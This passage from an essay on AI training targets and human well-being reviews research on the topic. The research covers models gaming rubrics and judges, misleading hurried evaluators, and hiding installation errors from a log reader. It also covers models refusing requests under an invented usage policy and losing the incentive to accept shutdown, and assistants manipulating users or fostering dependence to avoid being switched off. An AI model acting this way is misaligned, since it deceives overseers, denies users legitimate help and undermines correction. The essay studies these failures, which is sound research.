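The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Nobody has yet trained the same model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether quality holds up. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to things an answer should avoid, and the researchers describe this as consistent with its better balance. But the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't explain why the pattern was weaker there.

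The reference panel is also made up of models, which may share blind spots with each other and with the judges. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members agreed with the experts about as often as human graders usually agree with each other. This supports the rubric scores more than the overall ratings, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not check against experts. They also told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they tend to favour the untrained model. The researchers ran each training configuration only once.

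### Remedies that researchers tested in 2026

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried something close to Bevan and Hood's unpredictable inspections. At each training step, they removed a random part of every rubric before calculating the reward. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary then no longer reliably gets credit for it. Within each step, they scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

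Without dropout, their 8-billion-parameter model overoptimized. On a medical test it had not trained on, its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept climbing to 72 percent. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. A smaller model had the largest gain in medicine, 3 points. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and removing 60 percent did slightly worse than removing none.

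Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. In most runs, the peak was about equally high with or without dropout, so developers who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from using it.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If each of two copies independently has a 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50 percent, and doing so improved results further. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones lowered the score in medicine to 27.0 percent, from 28.2 percent without any remedy. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra weight concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was already learning to game.

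It is hard to know when to stop training if a reliable judge is too expensive to use often. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They let the model see the rubric while it writes answers, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's rubric score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. But because the signal tracks the rubric score, developers can't use it to detect that the rubric itself rewards bloated answers.

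Another remedy is to leave fewer decisions to the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. Where a criterion had a definite right answer, a language model only extracted the value from the response, and an ordinary program compared it with the correct one. The extracting model was not given the correct value, so it could not copy it. Across 15 tests, the method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than standard training that checks only the final answer.

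Yu and colleagues also gave the scoring system deliberately bad responses. Without the program, it wrongly gave credit on 15.1 percent of criteria for responses that never stated a final answer, and on 21.2 percent for responses designed to fool it. With the program, those rates fell to 11.5 and 18.0 percent. The improvement is modest because the system still relies on a language model to read the response and to judge it wherever there is no definite answer.

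About 61 percent of the criteria in the data for the scoring model had an answer that a program could check. The share would presumably be much lower for a standard of well-being. A program can confirm that Alice's blood pressure is healthy, but not that she has a good friend. The program would also accept a healthy reading that her assistant got by having her rest for an hour before every measurement.

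## How human and model judges make objective targets manipulable

When a program compares Alice's blood pressure with a healthy range, the assistant has nobody to persuade. Most objective criteria need a judge, though. If a doctor decides whether the assistant's medical advice is correct, the target becomes advice that the doctor judges correct, and it is often easier to change the doctor's belief than to improve the advice.

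Suppose the doctor approves correct answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*, and the assistant is right a fraction *c* of the time. Its average reward is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

With invented values of *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.6, the assistant earns 0.70. If it learns enough medicine to be right 70 percent of the time, it earns 0.75. If it learns no more medicine but makes its wrong answers convincing enough for the doctor to approve 60 percent of them, it earns 0.78. Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be right, because the extra reward for a correct answer, *a* − *b*, falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

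### Training against hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody tells a model to mislead anyone. They distinguished the oracle reward (whether an output is correct), the human reward (whether an evaluator with limited time judges it correct), and the training reward (an automatic stand-in for the human reward).

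In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The training reward came from a reward model fitted either to judgments of similar arguments or to general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. The oracle reward required it to pass all its tests, 34 on average.

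| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators were making an effort, since they earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the evaluators thought of. One evaluator became certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, although it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set.

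The models that Wen and colleagues trained on the oracle reward became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. In programming, the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass, so the misleading behaviour seems to come from rewarding models for looking correct rather than being correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found a serious problem with the question-answering results. The reward models never saw the passage, and the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. Because the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one version with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from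 49 to 72 percent, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the set-up as realistic, arguing that people with little time cannot check long documents either.

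The programming result is therefore the better evidence. Training cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. This may explain some of the unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. Both experiments used small models and hurried evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often ordinary training leads models to do so. Their rerun fits the formula above because once the model could find the right answer, it could earn approval more easily by being right than by misleading evaluators.

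In a separate experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of a model's responses the top rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

More time would help a rushed evaluator, but not one who cannot see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem. Let *G* be the true value of a sequence of events, and *G*_obs the value an evaluator expects given what she observed. If developers apply standard RLHF to her judgments, the optimal policy under that training is the one with the highest average *G*_obs.

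In their example, an agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that errors appear in the log, or it can suppress the error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that installation succeeds half the time. Reporting errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, while hiding them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. After a hidden failure, however, the evaluator sees a silent log. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that it conceals a failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, hiding errors appears to be worth

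0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6*p* = 3 − 3*p*.

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is below two thirds, so the agent learns to hide errors unless she is quite suspicious.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than the truly best policy because the evaluator overestimates it more. A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop her underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends his weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss next steps. Their main theorem is that, if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best.

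The evaluator's preferences never change in this model, and she chooses sensibly given what she believes, yet training still rewards the agent for misleading her. Developers could correct for her limited view if they knew exactly what she infers from each observation, and doing so produced the best policy in three of four small tests. But a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn how much she would mind the suppression, even from unlimited feedback.

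### Giving human judges more help

An obvious remedy is to have another AI system help the evaluator. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people checking the factual accuracy of a chatbot's sentences. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, so the researchers tested nine kinds of help on those.

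The only form of help that significantly improved people's accuracy was showing them the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow its mistakes. Combining the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident with majority votes of people shown the evidence where it was not gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice.

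Other studies differ on how readily people accept bad help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61 percent of participants who saw a model's suggestions adopted them even when the suggestions were wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases caught most of the system's mistakes, and its help did more good than harm.

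In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one side did not help. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 percent. These are improvements, but guessing would have scored 50 percent. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate, perhaps because their raters could already look things up.

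All these experiments used AI systems that were fixed in advance. A system in training can keep trying arguments until it finds ones that work on its judges, so the judges' accuracy in these experiments may be a poor guide to their accuracy when a system is optimized against them.

### Model judges under pressure

Developers can give a model judge far more to read than a person would tolerate, and run it on every output. But model judges learn from human writing and share some human weaknesses. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that judges' scores were vulnerable to seven persuasion techniques, including flattery, pity, and appeals to authority or the majority. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations, even when they weren't meant to persuade, shifted judges' verdicts about images about as much as deliberate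 persuasion did.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model against such a judge for a long time. The judge, a weaker Gemini model, decided whether each final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Eventually almost every solution contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

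In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. This kept the judge accurate for much longer. The peak score on new problems rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and the score did not collapse afterwards. A model trained against the answer key reached 77.3 percent. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the 2 extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

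Critics can manipulate judges too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped in three of five model pairings on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic.

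Models trained against a more careful judge may learn to deceive it in more elaborate ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained other models against them. Judges that gave a score without reasoning first were easy to exploit, and the stronger judge's scores fell. Judges that reasoned first produced models that the stronger judge also rated highly, but those models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter model using this strategy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which it had never trained against. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of quality if they share a weakness.

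### Targets that don't depend on anyone's opinion

A system has no judge to persuade when a mechanical check settles the matter. The clearest case is a proof checker, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from fixed rules. Proof checkers can still have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* (Lean, 2026) describes one in a widely used checker that could let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Lean's developers pushed a fix in July 2026, an hour after receiving the report, but there is no single line of code to correct when a judge can be persuaded.

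A checker also can't verify that a theorem means what its readers think it means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that a user can redefine the plus sign as multiplication, then get Lean to accept that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, but someone still has to read the definitions. Software tests are similarly limited because they check only the cases someone wrote down. Wen and colleagues trained programming models on mechanical tests in both versions, and the models learned to mislead people when there were only two tests.

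Developers can also have advice evaluated after its consequences are seen. In *RLHS* (2025), users rate a chatbot's advice after seeing the simulated consequences of following it, so the chatbot gains less by making a bad choice sound good. But the rating still expresses an attitude, which the advice may have changed, as exposure to conspiracy theories changed Bob's. A recorded outcome, such as whether the user had a heart attack, avoids this problem.

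### How much of a life can developers check, and when?

Only part of a person's welfare produces such records. Of the items on Nussbaum's list, developers could check length of life and much of bodily health with little need for anyone's opinion. They could also test some kinds of knowledge and confirm that Alice's assistant booked her flight. Someone would still have to judge how well she is doing in friendship, play and planning her own life, and Alice is usually best placed to do that.

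Even when an outcome is clear, researchers can rarely tell whether the assistant caused it. Suppose good advice raises the chance of avoiding a heart attack for ten years from 90 to 91 percent. Researchers would need a randomised trial with about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The trial would also take ten years, so its result would apply to a ten-year-old assistant.

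Training makes the delay worse because it needs many rounds of feedback. If it took 200 rounds and each had to wait a year for results, training would take 200 years, whereas a model judge could score all 200 rounds in days. Developers will therefore be tempted to train on predicted outcomes. But a prediction is another belief about whether the advice works, and the assistant can learn what leads to a favorable prediction.

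Developers might instead use a few real outcomes to keep a quick judge accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed while its reward from a model judge kept rising, but giving the judge the correct answer to 1 percent of the questions prevented the collapse. So few checks may not be enough for a system that advises people. The parts of Alice's life that leave records are not a random sample of it, so a capable assistant could learn to be accurate about her blood pressure, which is recorded, while being merely convincing about her friendships, which mostly aren't.

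## Comparing the two kinds of failure

Governments had to choose between the two kinds of target before AI developers did. National happiness had long been an official goal in Bhutan, and by 2012 Britain, France, Germany and China had also announced happiness policies. In *Happiness And Public Policies*, the economist Bruno Frey (2012) argued that a national happiness index would stop measuring happiness once a government made it the goal of policy, and that this would happen more easily than with material measures such as national income.

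Frey thinks happiness surveys are fairly reliable to begin with. People who report being happy sleep better and live longer, and they have little reason to lie while nothing depends on their answers. Once the happiness index becomes a policy goal, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government can punish the politicians by claiming to be less happy than she is, while the government's supporters can claim to be happier than they are. They can do this without spending money or being caught, because nobody can observe how happy they are. Statisticians calculate national income largely from what people buy and invest, so someone who wanted to distort it would have to spend money on things she didn't want. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, adds that he knows of no way to measure well-being that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully.

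Governments can distort the index too. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how officials could do this at each stage of a survey. They could exclude prisoners and include tourists, follow up with non-respondents only where people are probably happy, and put the questions in a favourable order. Afterwards, they could discard very unhappy answers as insincere, or change some answers. Deletions are hard to detect because there is no observable fact to compare an answer with.

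Frey concedes that governments manipulate objective statistics too, perhaps routinely. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7 percent when the real rate was about 24 percent. He therefore doesn't want a single material index either. He recommends many competing subjective and objective indices, some from trade unions and other groups outside government, because politicians would find it harder to manipulate them all.

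If this remedy works, a false happiness index is easier to expose than Frey suggests. It may be impossible to prove that officials deleted a particular answer, but an independent survey could show that the national average was too high, much as anyone can check official inflation against prices in shops. If two surveys disagree, however, no further fact about happiness could easily settle which is right.

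### Evidence of distortion

Angus Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) describes an accidental distortion in a survey measure of well-being. Gallup was asking about 1,000 Americans a day to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, after some questions about politics. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a random half of respondents. Their average answer was about 0.6 of a rung higher than the other half's. For unemployment to lower the average that much, three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs. Deaton estimates that the changes in income and unemployment during the financial crisis should have lowered it by only 0.06.

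Americans appeared to have more than recovered from the crisis by the spring of 2009 in the uncorrected figures, but in Deaton's corrected figures they still had not recovered by the end of 2010. Gallup's analysts noticed the problem themselves and added a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the ladder question, which removed most of the effect. Nobody had meant to manipulate the answers, but a government could manipulate them just by moving a few questions, and an outsider would need to see the questionnaire to detect it.

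Deliberate distortion is harder to document. Some accounts come from Jiangsu province in China, which surveyed residents by telephone to find out whether they had become "well-off". The blogger Guo Yukuan, retelling a Nanjing newspaper's report, says villagers in Shiqiao received a booklet of correct answers. If the interviewer asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, they were to say between 90 and 100. Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who took the call and answered correctly. Many telephones stopped working until the survey was over, most of them belonging to people who were poor or had argued with officials. A similar answer sheet from nearby Gaochun, translated in China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results*, gave residents positive answers to questions about housing, roads and air quality.

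These second-hand accounts support only part of Frey's argument. They describe officials coaching and selecting respondents, but no citizens lying on their own initiative to reward or punish a government. Both sets of answers also specified an income of about 8,000 yuan or more, so officials falsified an objective fact the same way they falsified a feeling. Both were easy to falsify because the province relied on what people said over the telephone, although it could have checked incomes against other records.

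Competing indices also help only if people can read about them. According to The World (2016), the Chinese authorities told websites to remove stories about a poll in which only 6 percent of Chinese people considered themselves happy.

### Honest reports of changed feelings

Frey and his co-authors write mostly about false reports of happiness. If an assistant changes how Alice feels, her reports can still be honest. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, briefly consider this possibility when they ask whether a government may lower people's material aspirations so that they appreciate what they get, or induce them to take a "happiness pill". They answer that citizens must settle such questions when they choose their constitution, because the goal of maximizing happiness gives no grounds for rejecting either measure.

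Frey's remedy is also weaker when people's feelings have actually changed. If Alice really is more content, every honest survey of her contentment will show it, whoever runs it. Only a measure of something else, such as her health, could reveal a problem. This is a better reason to mix subjective and objective indices than the risk of lying.

### How the failures compare

An objective target can fail because its standard is wrong or incomplete, or because the optimizer games an indicator. The table compares both failures with the case where the optimizer changes a person's attitudes.

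| | Changed attitudes | Wrong or incomplete standard | Gamed indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the optimizer | Whatever it takes to influence her | None | Low if it can persuade a judge, higher if someone measures the outcome |
| Can an outsider detect it? | Only by estimating what she would otherwise have wanted | Yes, by looking at what the standard leaves out | Yes, with an audit or a second indicator |
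| Will she still complain? | Often not | Yes, if she notices the harm | Yes, if she notices the harm |
| Can anyone undo it? | Perhaps, but she may not want them to | They can change the standard, but not always repair the harm | They can change the indicator, but not always repair the harm |
| Effect of a more capable optimizer | Cheaper, subtler and more lasting influence | Greater losses of whatever the standard omits | Gaming that is harder to detect |

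Doing harm takes less effort under a faulty objective standard than under a target based on people's attitudes. An assistant scored on attitudes has to discover how to change them, whereas one scored on a faulty standard does harm simply by scoring well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, while a system that can influence them easily often will. This advantage of attitude-based targets therefore shrinks as systems become more capable.

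The largest difference is whether the people affected complain. The English eye patients who lost their vision knew that something had gone wrong, and emergency patients contradicted the official waiting times. After the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he gives it the highest rating. His family might object, but they would be asking the developers to overrule a satisfied user.

When people don't complain about a system's influence, outsiders can't easily detect it by reading what the system wrote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave an opinion about public policy, finance or health, then either read information cards or discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to argue for one side.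 Afterwards they gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, including with money. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Developers who only count such techniques in transcripts could therefore miss effective influence.

Anyone who tried to restore Alice's old preferences would have to influence her a second time, against what she now wants, so changed attitudes may not be easier to reverse than lost eyesight.

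### Manipulation under an objective target

An assistant with an objective target may also have reason to change people's attitudes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Developers can't protect something delicate just by leaving it out of the reward, because it may affect things the reward includes. An assistant scored on Alice's blood pressure can have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over her fears, since its messages affect her fears, which affect whether she takes her tablets.

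Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of taking the tablets is worth 10 points of health. If accurate advice gives a 60 percent chance that Alice takes them, the advice is worth 6 points on average. If exaggerating her risk of a stroke raises the chance to 80 percent, exaggerating is worth 8 points, so the assistant will exaggerate even though nobody scores it on what she believes. It also has reason to stop her from switching it off. Making her dependent enough to keep it for five years instead of two is worth another 24 points, at 8 points a year.

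An assistant scored on Alice's blood pressure gains from frightening her only if that lowers her blood pressure, which at least makes her healthier, whereas an assistant scored on her satisfaction gains from any change that leaves her satisfied. This limit doesn't protect her if the standard is wrong. An assistant scored on thinness would gain by convincing her that she wants to be thin, and she would then stop raising the objections that offered the best chance of discovering the mistake.

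There is little direct evidence that systems pursuing health goals manipulate patients. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play a robot that tries to persuade a reluctant elderly patient to attend physiotherapy. The 27 people who rated the dialogues found the robot more persuasive when it was given the patient's age and former profession. But in the simplest version, the robot suggested rescheduling when the patient said he felt as if he had the flu. The patient was fictional, his lines were fixed, and the researchers had not trained the model to increase attendance. A system rewarded for every session attended would have less incentive to suggest rescheduling.

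Some objective goods also consist partly of attitudes. If friendship requires affection, an assistant can raise Alice's score by finding people she likes or by making her like the people she already knows. Autonomy is even harder to measure. If developers ask whether she endorses her choices, the assistant can get her to endorse them. They could instead define autonomy by how she came to her views, so that manipulation lowers the score, but a judge would then have to recognise manipulation. Objective targets are least open to manipulation for goods such as clean water, which do not consist of attitudes and which a system can often supply without changing anyone's attitudes.

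### Keeping a standard open to correction

Developers are unlikely to correct a wrong standard unless someone's objections reach them. If the assistant is scored only on Alice's health, her objections don't lower its score, so they have to reach the developers in some other way. Stutzer worries about a similar problem in government, that ranking policies by a well-being index could replace public debate about which problems matter. Attitude-based targets don't necessarily give people more of a say. Frey and Stutzer complain that maximizing happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations", and developers can't tell what is wrong from a satisfaction rating of 4 out of 10.

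The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a system should remain uncertain about its objective, so that it has reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), written with Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, a robot doesn't know how good its plan would be for a person. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or let her decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Going ahead is worth

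10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

on average. If the robot lets her decide, and she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the expected value is

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

Letting her decide is better than going ahead when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. If *p* is 0.6 and she never makes mistakes, letting her decide is worth 6 and going ahead is worth 2. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking. Russell's proposal concerns a person's preferences, but the same calculation applies if the robot's goal is her health, as long as her objections are evidence about it.

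A more capable robot may have less reason to ask. Once it is 95 percent sure of its plan, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Defenders can reply that Alice is better off if a better-informed robot overrules her, which is true if the robot's confidence is justified. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this confidence may not be justified. If developers misspecify which objectives the system considers possible, it can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. An assistant that considers many ways of valuing health, but none in which dread at mealtimes matters, could dismiss Alice's protests as errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has similarly objected that uncertainty gives a system reason to learn from people, but not to keep deferring to them once it has learned all it can.

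The calculation also assumes that the robot cannot change what it is uncertain about. Suppose again that *p* is 0.6 and that she never makes mistakes, but that the robot can talk her into wanting the plan. If the plan's value depends on what she wants afterwards, persuading her raises the expected value from 6 to 10. If its value is its effect on her health, persuading her to approve every plan lowers the expected value from 6 to 2, because she no longer rejects the harmful ones. In the second case, the robot has reason to leave her judgement alone, at least while it needs her to identify the harmful plans.

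## Tying the target to preferences the system cannot change

If developers score a robot on what a person wants after it has talked to her, the robot can raise its score by persuading her to want its plan. They could remove this incentive by scoring the plan on preferences the robot cannot change, such as the ones she had before they switched it on.

### The preferences a person starts with

In the notation of Carroll and colleagues' model, where θ is a person's state of mind, the *initial reward* objective evaluates every step from her state of mind at the start:

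maximise E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θ₀)].

Alice's assistant would gain nothing by making her content with fast food, because it is judged by the preferences she had when she asked for help. The obvious drawback is *lock-in*, holding a person to earlier preferences that she has since had good reason to change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy by this standard keeps him one, and draws him back in if he recovers by chance.

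Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in a cooking game, where a player carries onions to pots and finished soups to a counter, and comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Suppose she starts out liking only the soups. Delivering a single onion would shift half of her enjoyment to onions, so she would care less about the job the robot is scored on. The robot therefore has an incentive to block her when she reaches for an onion, even if the onion would help the team. Recording her preferences again every month may not help, since a player who has never handled onions will say she still likes soups.

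Developers also have to decide which preferences to record. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference (immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values), which can conflict at the same moment. Alice would give the assistant different starting preferences at lunchtime than in her doctor's waiting room, and it would keep to whichever it got. Lock-in could matter more when millions of people use such assistants, because societies revise their values partly through individuals changing their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and social ties across a population.

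A system scored on fixed preferences may still influence the person's mind, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

The ambitious Derek considers a life of poetry the best outcome, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there. He becomes someone who scores each further step at −10, but his new opinion doesn't affect the assistant's score, which would not fall even if he were unhappier. His change of mind is a side effect of the life he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from the change itself.

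### The preferences she would have had anyway

To avoid lock-in, developers could let a person's preferences develop, but only as they would have developed without the system. The *natural shifts* objective weights each possible state of mind by its probability under the inaction policy, π₀:

maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θ)].

Suppose Alice, left alone, would have a 70 percent chance of still wanting to lose weight in June and a 30 percent chance of no longer caring. The assistant's actions in June then get 70 percent of their score from how well they serve a desire to lose weight and 30 percent from how well they serve Alice if she doesn't care, whatever she actually wants by then.

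This doesn't solve the problem in Derek's case. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet, so every outcome is still scored by the preferences of the ambitious Derek. The clickbait example fails in the same way. A reader who saw only ordinary news would never become disillusioned, and would go on rating each clickbait headline above an ordinary story. The best policy by this standard therefore keeps serving clickbait forever to an actual reader who is sick of it.

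The rule also depends heavily on how developers define inaction. They have to predict how a person would have changed without the system, which becomes harder the longer she uses it. After ten years, the alternative to Alice's assistant might be a rival company's assistant or a brother who sells diet pills. Those influences aren't necessarily better than the assistant's, and the rule prevents the assistant from helping her develop better preferences than she would have reached without it.

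Carroll and colleagues' *constrained real-time reward* objective forbids all influence. The system maximises real-time reward, in which the person evaluates each step as she is at the time. But it may only use policies that leave every possible course of her states of mind exactly as likely as if the system did nothing. This rule protects both Derek and the news reader. However, in all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing, so the personal trainer never nudges Diana off the couch.

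A chatbot could hardly operate under the constraint, since a state of mind includes beliefs and almost any useful answer changes a belief. Developers could permit small departures from the natural path, but then they would need a way to measure the distance between two states of mind and a limit on that distance. An optimizer would go all the way to the limit, making whichever changes raised its score the most.

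### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's proposal allows a system to affect a person's mind, but gives it no credit for what it achieves that way. They divide the world into a *delicate* part, such as a user's political beliefs, and everything else. In the causal diagram, an action can then reach the reward by three routes:

- action → rest of the world → reward
- action → delicate part → reward
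- action → rest of the world → delicate part → reward

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part of the state. Developers choose a default action, *ā*, and estimate *Z*(*ā*), the state the delicate part would have been in after that action. They then score the actual action, *a*, as *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) instead of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). This amounts to removing the arrows in the causal diagram that lead from the action, directly or indirectly, into the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system with this objective has no instrumental control incentive over anything delicate.

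They illustrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a man is standing on the short route, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary optimizer would push him. If the developers treat his position as delicate, they score the short route as if he were still standing there, so the robot gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. It adapts to changes in the delicate part of its environment but has no reason to cause them.

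In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued, though, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think political views may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. If the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalise him, a recommender will radicalise him by recommending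 them, even though it has no incentive to.

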